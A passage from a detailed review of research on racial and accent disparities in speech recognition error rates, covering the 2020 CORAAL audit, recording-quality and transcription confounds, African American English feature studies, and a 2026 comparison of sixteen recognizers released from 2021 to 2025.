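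Koenecke and colleagues warn that each site has too few speakers to tell whether the pattern reflects the place or the particular people interviewed. They also report that men had a higher density than women (0.13 against 0.096), in line with the men's higher error rate. But the difference in density is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Dialect density is also a crude measure because it gives a missing final consonant the same weight as a grammatical feature such as "done changed". The average snippet had 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar, so the score mostly reflects pronunciation. Two other linguists each recoded ten snippets, and their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74. These correlations are high, but the samples were very small, and a correlation doesn't show whether one coder consistently counted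 more features than another.

### Vocabulary and grammar

Words missing from the systems' vocabularies cannot account for the gap between Black and white speakers. The companies do not publish their vocabularies, so Koenecke and colleagues approximated each one by listing every word the system had written anywhere in the study. Google's list had 8,852 words and covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of those white speakers said. The other four systems' lists also covered 98% to 99% for both groups. The check concerns only spelling, and a system with "ask" in its vocabulary may still lack the pronunciation "aks".

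The next suspect was the language model. Its standard score is perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log P(word i | all earlier words) )

The sum runs from the second word to the last of N words. The calculation averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, then reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. If a model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as though it had to choose among 50 equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the words better.

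The companies' language models were not available, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins. All three found the Black speakers' transcripts easier to predict:

| Language model | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

This was unexpected, because the same models did badly on AAE grammar. Under GPT-2, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". "Where they from?" had a perplexity of 570, compared with 20 for "where are they from?", but the difference was small between "we able to fight for the cause" (54) and the version with "we're" (51). Koenecke and colleagues explain the contradiction partly by vocabulary. The Black speakers used 5,651 different words and the white speakers 6,280, and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict. The grammatical features must also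 have had little effect on the average because there was only one for every two snippets.

The perplexity test makes grammar an unlikely cause of the overall gap, but it does not rule out grammar causing errors in the sentences where it differs. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, examined this for habitual "be", as in "I be in my office by 7:30", which a recognizer may turn into a statement about the future, "I'll be in my office by 7:30". In more than 100 hours of CORAAL recordings, they found 376 cases of habitual "be" and 2,974 other uses of "be". When Google's recognizer received one utterance at a time, it got 33% of the habitual cases right and 72% of the others. The difference remained after they adjusted for background noise, speech rate and the amount of context. The words around a habitual "be" also had more errors.

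*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) directly compared a feature of grammar with one of pronunciation by running 10,036 CORAAL utterances through five recognizers. A missing "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised an utterance's WER more than a simplified consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". The simplified cluster mostly affected only the word it occurred in. Some of the extra errors from missing verbs may occur because recognizers insert the verb, which scoring counts as a mistake.

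These results are compatible with the 2020 study. A difference in grammar can do more damage each time, but differences in pronunciation were seven times as common in the 150 coded snippets. Reducing the average gap would start with pronunciation, while preventing changes of meaning would also require dealing with grammar.

### The same words from different speakers

The most direct test held the words constant. Koenecke and colleagues searched the transcripts for phrases of at least five words said by both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age. They found 206, such as "and then a lot of the" and "and my mother was a".

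| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 2.3 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 1.9 |

On identical phrases, the word error rate averaged over the five systems was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The paper concludes that the gap was "equally large" on these phrases, which is true of the ratio, about two in both tests. The gap in percentage points fell from 16 to about ten, because short phrases made of common words are easier to transcribe for all speakers. Anyone who measures the gap in points could argue that differences in what people said explain part of the original 16. The ratio is the more natural measure here, since both groups' error rates fell by about half, but we can't tell from this test alone which measure is right.

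Since the words were the same, one speaker's version must have had more errors because of the sound or the surrounding speech, not the vocabulary or grammar within the phrase. A fragment like "and then a lot of the" comes from the middle of a longer sentence, and if the recognizer processed the whole sentence, an error on a neighboring word could have caused errors in the phrase.

Koenecke and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in pronunciation and prosody, which includes rhythm, pitch and stress. They infer that the acoustic models are weak, likely because the training recordings included too few Black speakers. The phrase test provides less support for each successive claim. It shows that the audio contributes to the gap, but the audio also reflects the microphone, room and recording format, which the test did not hold constant. The shortage of training data is a reasonable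 guess, since the researchers could not inspect the five companies' data.

### Region and recording equipment

The white speakers were all Californians and the Black speakers all lived in the East, so some of the gap could be regional. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge this but think AAE is the main cause, because WER rises with dialect density and because error rates were similar in Sacramento, a state capital, and Humboldt County, which is rural. The second reason is weak, because both places are in California and white speakers from eastern North Carolina might have fared differently. The researchers called for a comparison within one region. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) later made one in Washington State, in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, and found average WERs of 20% and 15%, but with only four speakers per group.

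The other limit the paper names is recording equipment. Interviewers recorded Princeville on cassette tape in 2004 and the other sites digitally between 2014 and 2017. Princeville had both the highest dialect density and the highest error rate, so the tape could explain part of the link between the two. It can't explain the 31% median in Washington, DC, which was recorded digitally. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that the gap between ethnic groups in a different dataset, Fair-speech, also persisted after adjusting for background noise.

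Koenecke and colleagues published their code and the Black speakers' transcripts, but to protect privacy they released only error rates for the white speakers. Anyone can test a new recognizer on the CORAAL snippets of Black speakers, but repeating the original comparison also requires access to the Californian recordings of white speakers.

### How the companies responded

Apple and Microsoft declined to comment to The New York Times, and IBM did not reply. Google's spokesman said the company had worked on recognizing variations of speech for several years and would continue. Amazon pointed to a web page about its constant improvements. In a later statement quoted in Communications of the ACM, Amazon called fairness "one of our core AI principles" and mentioned tools for finding bias in machine-learning models. In these statements, neither Google nor Amazon disputed the error rates or gave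 its own figures for Black speakers.

Zion Mengesha, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, then worked with Google staff on a study of how recognition errors affect African American users. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that the errors made people feel "othered". Mojarad and Tang, citing the same study, add that people changed how they spoke to be recognized. In *Toward fairness in speech recognition*, Amazon later grouped users by ZIP code and tested ways to narrow the gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

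Microsoft gave the most specific account, two years after the study. It wrote that its testing before release "had not accounted satisfactorily for the rich diversity of speech" across backgrounds and regions (Microsoft, 2022). It had since hired a sociolinguist and tried to collect more varied recordings, which it said was difficult to do respectfully. The statement gives no new error rates, so it does not show whether the gap shrank.

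Koenecke suggested in Scientific American's *How Speech-Recognition Software Discriminates against Minority Voices* that companies use the study as a preliminary benchmark and repeat it as their systems change. Because CORAAL is public, a company could also train on it, and a better score would then be little evidence of better performance for speakers outside the collection. Sharad Goel, who oversaw the research, wanted independent experts to do the testing and told Stanford Engineering, "We can't count on companies to regulate themselves." Academic researchers have since tested newer recognizers on several varieties of English and, as Mojarad and Tang report, found no reliable narrowing of the gap. Microsoft publishes a fairness assessment of its recognizer, *Speech-to-text fairness information*, which lists groups by age and gender but gives no results by race or dialect.

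## Recording quality, region, transcription and dialect as causes of the gap

The 2020 audit found a 16-point gap in word error rate (WER) between Black and white Americans, but the two groups differed in more than dialect. Some of the Black speakers' interviews were on cassette tape, the groups lived on opposite sides of the country, and the reference transcripts came from two separate projects. Later studies suggest that recording quality accounts for part of the gap and transcription style for a smaller part, while the evidence on region is too limited to estimate its share. Researchers have also measured how many errors are associated with individual features of African American English (AAE), which tests the dialect explanation more directly than comparing groups does.

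### Tape recordings from Princeville

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, asked whether old recordings had made AAE seem harder to recognize than it is. CORAAL combines interviews that different researchers recorded over half a century. Its 2021 release had seven sets from six places. The Princeville interviews and an early set from Washington, DC, were recorded on tape, and the other five sets digitally. The recording setup also varied among the digital sets, since the interviewees in New York City had no microphone of their own.

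Li and colleagues split the interviews into single utterances and ran them through a large version of Whisper. The WER was 56% for Princeville and 25% to 27% for the two sets from Georgia. To separate the effect of the town's speech from that of recording quality, they also tested Whisper on *This Side of the River*, a professionally recorded documentary in which Princeville residents talk about everyday topics. Whisper's WER was 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents in the film.

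The 27-point difference is better read as an upper limit on the effect of tape in this comparison than as an estimate of it, because the film differs from the tapes in other ways that would make it easier to transcribe. The tapes would account for nearly half of Whisper's errors in Princeville if only the recording differed, but the film also has different speakers, and the paper does not report how many. Filmmakers tend to keep the clearest passages, and people may speak more carefully on camera. Whisper may also have been trained on the film, since its training data came from internet audio and the film is on YouTube.

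The damage from poor sound also seems to depend on how much speech the recognizer receives at once. When Whisper processed whole Princeville interviews, including the interviewer's side, its WER was 33% instead of 56%. Its WER was 22% on whole interviews from the early Washington set, also on tape, which matched the average for all seven sets. On single utterances from those tapes, however, Whisper did considerably worse than on most of the digital sets. One possible reason is that more context helps a recognizer make up for poor sound.

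Li and colleagues call the problem "confounding by provenance". Recording quality is a confounder here because it affects word error rate (WER) and differs between sites that also differ in dialect, even though using a cassette recorder has no causal link to how people in Princeville talk.

Princeville's language is also unusual. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each set and tested how well it predicted the other sets, one character at a time. The models had perplexities between 9.0 and 13.8 on the Princeville transcripts, compared with 6.7 to 10.7 on all the others. The model trained on transcripts from Valdosta, Georgia, the other rural site, predicted Princeville best. This comparison used only text, so the tapes cannot have caused the difference. Because Princeville differs in both sound and language, its interviews alone cannot show how much each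 contributes to the gap.

Princeville supplied 21 of the 73 Black speakers in the 2020 study, and its median WER was 38%, against 20% in Rochester. If tape caused that entire 18-point difference and every speaker contributed equally, removing its effect would lower the Black speakers' average by about five points (18 × 21/73), leaving about 11 points of the 16-point gap. As noted earlier, tape also cannot explain the high error rate in Washington.

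Martin and Tang's 2020 study of the word "be" in CORAAL provides some evidence against noise as the main cause. They estimated the ratio of speech to background noise in every clip and found that it had no consistent effect on either recognizer's accuracy. But this ratio does not measure every way that tape can degrade speech. An old cassette can lose the high frequencies that distinguish "s" from "f" without adding much noise.

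Li and colleagues also tried to improve Whisper by training it further on CORAAL, which cut the average WER on held-out utterances from 34% to 27%. But they split the data by utterance, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data, and some of the improvement may come from familiarity with their voices. On the film, the retrained model had a WER of 82%, almost three times that of the original. It had adapted to something about the collection that did not carry over even to other residents of the same town. A better score on CORAAL is therefore weak evidence that a recognizer has become better at AAE.

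### Comparisons within and between regions

The Pacific Northwest study by Scott and colleagues removes the difference in region. All of its speakers were longtime residents of Washington State, and the interviewers recorded them under similar conditions. They identified as African American, white, Mexican American or members of the Yakama Nation, a Native American people. The main task was to read words in a fixed sentence, "write ____ today", which rules out differences in vocabulary and grammar. The researchers ran the recordings through four commercial recognizers in 2022:

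| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Mexican American | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The average gap between Black and white speakers was five points, compared with 16 in the 2020 audit. The 2020 audit used conversation, in which dialect features are more frequent and pronunciation is less careful, so the comparison does not show that region caused the 11-point difference. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's system had the same error rate for Black and white speakers.

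Without IBM, the average error rates for the three minority groups are almost identical, at 19% to 20%, compared with 12% for white speakers. Features specific to AAE cannot explain why Mexican American and Yakama speakers did just as badly. Each group's pronunciation may cause its own problems, or the four white speakers may have happened to read very clearly.

The sample is too small to tell. The paper reports four speakers per group, but its count of dialect features lists three Black, four white, four Mexican American and five Yakama speakers. Scott's (2023) master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*, appears to describe the same experiment. It gives the same uneven numbers and adds that the speakers also read a fable aloud. (Scott worked for Amazon at the time, though not on its recognizer.) With three Black speakers, one person with an unusual voice or a poor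 recording could produce a five-point gap.

To find the pronunciations behind the errors, Scott and colleagues then marked eleven features in the recordings and counted how often each coincided with an error. Two vowel features stood out for Black speakers. One was pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, which many people in the western United States don't do. Recognizers sometimes wrote "cot" when a speaker who kept the two vowels apart said "caught". The other was pronouncing "pen" like "pin". The thesis found that a simplified consonant cluster, such as "tes'" for "test", coincided with errors more often for Yakama and white speakers than for Black speakers.

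The paper's own counts do not establish its conclusion that pronunciation is the main source of the gap. Across the four systems, the three features with published counts coincided with 36 of the 6,305 errors on Black speakers' words (about 0.6%) and 26 of the 4,951 errors on white speakers' words (about 0.5%), so these features did not cause most of the errors. The white speakers also kept "cot" and "caught" apart nearly as often as the Black speakers did (4.0 times per person against 4.3).

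A different method gives a much higher figure. Scott reports that in 2022 Wassink and colleagues tested Microsoft's recognizer on roughly the same speakers and attributed at least 20% of its errors to dialect features. They judged the cause of every error instead of checking whether a listed feature was present, and they also included conversational speech. Judging errors one by one finds more causes, but the results depend on the judge, who already knows what the speaker said and what the recognizer wrote.

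Region can also produce errors without any difference in race or ethnicity. In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) compared two groups of speakers from Appalachia, one from eastern Tennessee, where people have Southern accents, and one from central Pennsylvania, where they do not. Both groups read aloud a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and a standard test passage. DARLA, a Dartmouth system for linguistic research, misidentified more vowels in the Tennessee recordings. The researchers attributed 50.2% of those errors to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of connected changes in how Southerners pronounce their vowels.

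The test measured vowels rather than words, so it does not show how much worse a transcript would be. It also used a research tool instead of a commercial recognizer. However, according to the notice for the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors Webinar*, held in December 2026, a spot check with a newer end-to-end system suggests the errors persist. The notice also says that errors still occurred for people who said they adjusted their speech, largely because of vowel shifts. Speakers can avoid a word or grammatical form they know is stigmatized, but they may not notice their vowels. If so, advising users to speak more "clearly" will not fix these errors.

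The Appalachian result makes the 2020 comparison harder to interpret, because AAE and Southern white speech share features. The Southern vowels that caused trouble in Tennessee include the "i" of "right", which can sound more like "raht". Scott's list of AAE features includes a closely related pronunciation, "tahm" for "time". Some of what the 2020 audit attributed to AAE might therefore also have appeared among white speakers from North Carolina. Those speakers would then be receiving unequal service too, but the racial gap within the region would be narrower.

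### What the human transcriber writes

A recognizer's error rate depends on the reference transcript as well as on the recognizer. Suppose someone says "he a pastor", a sentence from the 2020 audit, and the recognizer writes "he's a pastor". If the reference has the speaker's own words, the recognizer has made one substitution in three words, a WER of 33%. If the human transcriber also wrote "he's a pastor", the WER is 0%. Against that second reference, a recognizer that correctly wrote "he a pastor" would have a WER of 33%.

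Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, measured how much such choices matter. They obtained six transcripts of each recording in about ten hours of CORAAL interviews. One came from the linguists who built CORAAL, two from human transcribers at the transcription company Rev, and one from another company, Amberscript. The other two came from Rev's own recognizer and Whisper. For one of the human transcripts from Rev, the researchers added an accent tag meant to attract transcribers who know AAE. Five of the seven researchers worked at Rev.

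Heuser and colleagues scored the human transcripts against one another, as if one were a machine's output, and found WERs from about 10% to 20%. The two Rev transcripts were the most alike, and the linguists' and Amberscript's differed the most. A recognizer's WER could change by about five percentage points depending on which human transcript served as the reference.

These figures include real mistakes, since professional transcribers also mishear words. To find out how much was style, Heuser and colleagues wrote automatic tests for three kinds of difference:

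- **Verbatim or edited:** whether the transcript includes "um", repeated words and false starts.
- **Grammar:** whether it keeps AAE forms or replaces them with mainstream ones. This took 17 separate tests.
- **Short forms:** whether it has "gonna" or "going to", and "she'll" or "she will".

Verbatim style accounted for the largest share of the differences, followed by grammar, while short forms mattered little. Whisper tended to leave out more of the hesitations and repetitions, so it scores worse against a verbatim reference. A user who wants readable captions might prefer Whisper's version.

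The differences in grammar may come partly from the instructions transcribers receive. Rev's style guide tells them to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who hears "he a pastor" cannot do both unless they count AAE grammar among those conventions. A recognizer trained on transcripts that standardize the dialect may learn to do the same. Heuser and colleagues suggest that Rev clarify the guide and let customers choose whether to keep a speaker's grammar. The choice could matter a great deal in a court record, since changing "he be late" to "he's late" turns a statement about a habit into one about a single occasion.

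Differences in verbatim style can affect both groups' WER, so they don't necessarily explain the racial gap. Koenecke and colleagues had also removed filler words before scoring. Heuser and colleagues' study had no white speakers, so it can't show whether style raises one group's WER more than the other's. AAE grammar can add errors only for people who use it, but the 2020 data suggest that this effect is small. The Black speakers' snippets averaged about 49 words, and those that a linguist coded averaged half an AAE grammatical feature each, or roughly one per hundred words. If recognizers had standardized every one of these features, causing one error each time, this would have added about one percentage point to the Black speakers' WER.

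Transcription style could matter much more when the gap is smaller, such as the five points in the Pacific Northwest study, although that study's fixed sentences limited how much transcripts could vary. The risk of a distorted comparison is greatest when different teams transcribe the two groups. Heuser and colleagues conclude that a single reference transcript may not be enough to judge a recognizer. One remedy is to have several people transcribe the same speech and accept any version that a competent listener might write.

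Differences in transcription style explain only a few of the worst transcripts. Li and colleagues used a language model to compare the meaning of Whisper's transcripts with that of the human ones. Of the 766 utterances with a WER above 80% but no more than 100%, only 53 (7%) had a similarity score above 0.8, where 1 means the same. The rest had most likely lost part of the speaker's meaning, although such scores can miss a dropped "not".

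### Errors from single dialect features

Comparing utterances with and without a dialect feature tests the effect of dialect more directly, because both sets can come from speakers of AAE. Martin and Tang did this in an early study of habitual "be". As described in the previous section, Google's recognizer transcribed this form correctly less than half as often as other uses of "be". DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer, got 8% of the habitual cases right and 39% of the others.

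More context didn't help Google's recognizer with habitual "be". When Martin and Tang gave it a speaker's full turn instead of a single utterance, its accuracy on other uses of "be" rose from 72% to 77%, but its accuracy on habitual "be" fell from 33% to 29%. The drop is small, but it fits the idea that extra context makes a language model trained mostly on mainstream English more likely to choose the wrong reading.

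They also described a possible "domino effect", in which one misrecognized word makes the next one harder to predict. If this is common, an utterance with two dialect features should have more errors than the two features would cause separately. Tests of one feature at a time would then underestimate recognizers' errors on ordinary AAE, where features occur together.

Mojarad and Tang tested this in November 2026 with one feature of pronunciation and one of grammar. The first was consonant cluster reduction ("tes'" for "test"), which happens in many varieties of English. The second was the null copula, a missing "is" or "are" ("she happy"). They sorted their 10,036 utterances, from 223 speakers, into three sets: 4,891 with a word that could lose its final consonant, 2,706 with a place for "is" or "are", and 2,439 with both.

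The study ran the recordings through five speech recognizers of three designs. The two Kaldi systems have separate acoustic and language models and differ mainly in training data (250 or 2,500 hours). The two wav2vec 2.0 systems were trained first on unlabeled audio and then on transcribed audiobooks. They output letters without a separate language model, and the larger has about three times as many parameters. The fifth recognizer was the smallest English version of Whisper.

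| Recognizer | Overall WER | Extra WER with a null copula, in points | Odds ratio for full clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, less data | 56.4% | 9.7 | 2.14 |
| Kaldi, more data | 55.3% | 13.6 | 2.16 |
| wav2vec 2.0, smaller | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0, larger | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.56 |
| Whisper, smallest | 28.5% | 11.7 | 1.23 |

The last column shows the odds that a recognizer gets a word exactly right when the speaker pronounces the whole cluster, divided by the odds when the speaker reduces it. If a recognizer gets 70% of the full forms right, an odds ratio of 2.16 means it gets 52% of the reduced forms right, and a ratio of 1.23 means it gets 65% right.

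All five recognizers therefore had trouble with reduced clusters, but the effect on the whole utterance was small, at most 3.2 points. That estimate counted an utterance once for every cluster word in it. When each utterance counted only once, only the larger wav2vec 2.0 still showed a reliable effect, of two to three points.

The true effect of cluster reduction may be larger than these figures, because the labels were unreliable. A program matched the audio against both pronunciations to label each cluster as full or reduced. On 2,714 words, it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 60%, not far above chance. Random labeling errors mix the two groups and make any difference between them look smaller.

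Scoring rules may push the estimate the other way. CORAAL's transcribers write "test" even when the speaker says "tes'". Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" or "dat", which matches the sound but counts as an error. They did not measure how often this happened.

Recognizers do seem to have the information they need to handle reduced clusters. Earlier in the year, *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) had examined the internal representations of both models. A simple classifier could tell from these representations whether a cluster was full or reduced, and a reduced cluster still contained traces of the missing consonant. The labels came from the same kind of automatic matching, so the classifier may partly have learned that program's biases.

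Speech rhythm may contribute to the gap, along with pronunciation differences such as dropped consonants. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that AAE speakers whose vowels varied more in length got worse transcripts, while rhythm made no difference for speakers of General American English. However, they tested seven measures of rhythm, which raises the chance of a false positive.

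### What a missing verb adds to the error rate

The null copula raised WER by 10 to 14 points in every system, but the utterances were short, so a single added word could produce an increase of that size. Adding "is" to "she happy" raises WER by ten points in a ten-word utterance and by 14 in a seven-word one. Leaving out the verb also shortens the reference, which makes any other error count for more. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the recognizers wrote where the verb was missing, so added verbs could account for much of the effect.

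However, added verbs cannot be the whole explanation. In utterances with both features, all five recognizers were less likely to get the cluster word right when "is" or "are" was missing elsewhere in the utterance. The odds of an exact match were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when the verb was present. The null copula was therefore associated with errors on words that were in both the recording and the reference.

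This result is also confounded by recording site. The examples with and without the verb came from different mixtures of CORAAL sites, and the statistical models did not adjust for site. In the set with both features, most examples with a verb came from the digital Washington interviews, while many without one came from other places and periods, including tapes from the 1960s. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that where and how the interviewers recorded the speech may explain part of the effect. A fairer test would compare utterances with and without the verb from the same speaker on the same recording.

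### Why the effects add up

If a null copula adds 10 points and a reduced cluster adds 2, an utterance with both should be about 12 points worse, or more than that if the effects compound. Mojarad and Tang found no sign of compounding in any of the five systems in the full set. In the utterance-level models, all five estimates of the combined effect were slightly below the sum of the separate effects.

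There are two suggested reasons why consonant cluster reduction and null copula showed no clear interaction. First, a reduced cluster changes the sound of a word that is still there, while a null copula removes a word from the sentence, so a recognizer can fail at one without making the other harder. Second, one effect is much larger than the other, which makes an interaction difficult to detect.

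That second reason also weakens the test. Cluster reduction hardly changed the utterance's WER, so the expected result is almost the same whether the effects add or compound. The 95% intervals are consistent with a combined effect up to eight points smaller or four points larger than the sum of the separate effects. A separate test on the cluster words themselves was more informative, because cluster reduction had a clear effect there in four of the five systems. It showed no compounding either, except in one subset for one system. With 30 tests, one or two such exceptions are likely by chance.

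If this holds more widely, an auditor could test features one at a time and add up the results instead of collecting every combination. Mojarad and Tang warn that the effects of two grammatical features, such as the null copula and habitual "be", might still compound because both change the structure of the sentence. Dialect density gives every feature the same weight, and the unequal effects are another reason not to do so.

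### What larger models changed

Better recognizers made fewer errors overall, but the penalty for dialect features did not reliably shrink. The larger wav2vec 2.0 had a WER almost six points lower than the smaller one, but its penalty for a null copula was two points higher. The Kaldi system trained on ten times as much data improved by only one point overall, and its null-copula penalty was four points higher. Mojarad and Tang did not test whether these increases were statistically reliable, so we can safely conclude only that the penalty didn't fall.

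Reducing a consonant cluster did less harm to recognition of the word itself in the larger wav2vec 2.0 model than in the smaller one (odds ratios of 1.56 and 1.93). But the larger model was the only system in which reduced clusters reliably raised the error rate of the whole utterance. More data did not change Kaldi's odds ratio.

Whisper had by far the lowest overall WER, so a penalty of a given size is a larger share of its average. Its 11.7-point penalty for a null copula equals about 40% of its average WER, while the penalty for the Kaldi system with less data equals 17% of that system's average. As a recognizer improves, errors from a dialect's grammar can therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if they are no more frequent than before.

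All five recognizers were old or small by 2026 standards. The Whisper model has only 39 million parameters, and none of the five used a large language model to write the transcript. A large language model might restore "test" from "tes'" more reliably, because the surrounding words make the intended word obvious. It might also be more likely to change "she happy" to "she's happy", because that is more common in its training text.

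## Sixteen recognizers released from 2021 to 2025, compared on minority accents

After the 2020 audit, Google and Amazon said they were still working on their recognizers. If ordinary progress also closes the gaps between accents, those gaps are temporary and need no special effort. To test whether this happens, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *Connecting the Dots*) ran 16 recognizers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on the same recordings. They found large gaps throughout the period and little evidence of a steady decline.

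### The systems and the recordings

The 16 systems belong to ten families. The oldest is Mozilla's DeepSpeech and the newest is Omnilingual, which Meta built to transcribe more than 1,600 languages. The others are three versions of Whisper, four of OWSM (a Carnegie Mellon project to reproduce Whisper with public data), two of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio, Meta's MMS and SeamlessM4T, and one system each from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google.

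Metzger and colleagues wanted recordings that the makers had not used as benchmarks. They started with 39 collections and kept four, which they divided into eight datasets:

- **Speech Accent Archive:** people with many first languages read the same short passage.
- **L2-Arctic (two datasets):** speakers of six first languages read sentences from books and describe a series of pictures.
- **OpenSLR83:** people from six parts of the UK and Ireland read sentences.
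- **ALLSSTAR (four datasets):** 102 people with 21 first languages, and 26 native speakers, read from *The Little Prince*, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two lists of short sentences from a hearing test.

In every dataset except OpenSLR83, the speakers with minority accents learned English as a second language. None of the datasets covers African American English (AAE), so the study does not update the 2020 audit.

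For each dataset, the researchers picked the accent with the highest average word error rate (WER). The gap is that accent's WER minus the standard accent's WER. The standard accent is standard southern British English in OpenSLR83 and mainstream US English in the other datasets.

### Large gaps and an uncertain trend

Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English in OpenSLR83 to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

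Picking the worst accent exaggerates the gap. ALLSSTAR has about five speakers per first language, so the accent with the highest WER may just have the speakers with the poorest microphones. If all accents were equally easy to recognize but individual speakers' WERs had a standard deviation of ten points, an average over five speakers would have a standard error of about 4.5 points (10/√5). The highest of 21 such averages would then typically be about eight points too high. Testing more recognizers doesn't reduce this error, because they all transcribe the same speakers.

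The 26-point gap is well above what this effect would produce. The nine-point Irish gap is less certain because it comes from 50 recordings, all of men, while the other OpenSLR83 accents had equal numbers of recordings of men and women. A worst-group gap is still useful because an average over 21 accents could hide an accent that a system barely transcribes. An auditor can avoid exaggerating the gap by using half of the speakers to pick the worst accent and the other half to measure its gap.

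Metzger and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each system's release date and its gap. A value of −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every release, and 0 would mean no trend. The decline was statistically significant on two of the eight datasets, OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and the read part of L2-Arctic (−0.60). On L2-Arctic, the system that did best for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR83, the gap grew again with the latest releases, and Omnilingual's was back at the average for the whole period.

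The other six datasets do not show that the gap stayed the same. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about −0.5 to be significant. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of −0.5 about half the time, and one of −0.3 about four times in five. The real power is probably lower, because versions of Whisper or OWSM are not independent of one another. However, only the OpenSLR83 result would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. The study therefore gives good evidence against a strong, steady decline across these datasets, but it could easily have missed a slow one.

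### Jumps between systems and Mean Degradation

The gaps widened and narrowed because some newer systems did much worse than older ones. The largest jump was between the second version of Whisper's largest model, released in December 2022, and MMS, released five months later. The WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points on one of the hearing-test lists and by 45 points on the other. The standard accent's WER rose considerably less.

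Recognizers that scored well on common benchmarks also had such losses. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen has an error rate of about 5% on a leading public leaderboard, but its WER for Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince* was 10 points higher than the 2022 Whisper's. Canary-Qwen transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say".

Metzger and colleagues summarize these losses with a measure they call Mean Degradation. It compares every system with every older one, keeps only the cases in which the newer system has a higher WER, and averages the increases:

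Mean Degradation = average of (WER of newer system − WER of older system), over all pairs where this is above zero

Three invented systems show how it works:

| | System A, 2021 | System B, 2023 | System C, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accent | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Minority accent | 20% | 40% | 25% |

For the standard accent, the WER rises only from A to B, by one point, so the Mean Degradation is one point. For the minority accent, the WER rises by 20 points from A to B and by five from A to C. The 15-point fall from B to C does not count, so the Mean Degradation is (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 points.

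Mean Degradation measures the typical size of a setback, but not how often setbacks happen or how much progress outweighs them. An accent whose WER went from 60% to 20% and then to 25% would have a Mean Degradation of five points, even though its WER fell by 35 points overall. One bad system can also count several times. MMS was the fifth release, so it can contribute up to four increases, one for each earlier system. Accents with high error rates also tend to have larger swings. If every accent's WER doubled, one that started at 15% would rise by 15 points, while one that started at 3% would rise by three.

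| Dataset | Minority accent | Its Mean Degradation, in points | Standard accent's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
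| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The minority accent had the larger figure in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in all but OpenSLR83 and the Speech Accent Archive. The researchers chose these accents for their high error rates, which makes large swings more likely. But they also ranked all the accents in each dataset, which does not depend on that choice. Mainstream US English had the second-smallest Mean Degradation of 21 or 22 accents in each of the four ALLSSTAR datasets. This is better evidence that the standard accent is unusually well protected from degradation, although the four datasets share speakers.

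The unscripted L2-Arctic result deserves little weight. The collection has no recordings of native speakers describing the pictures, so one of the researchers made a single recording as the standard. No statistical test can show from one speaker how well the recognizers would have handled other Americans.

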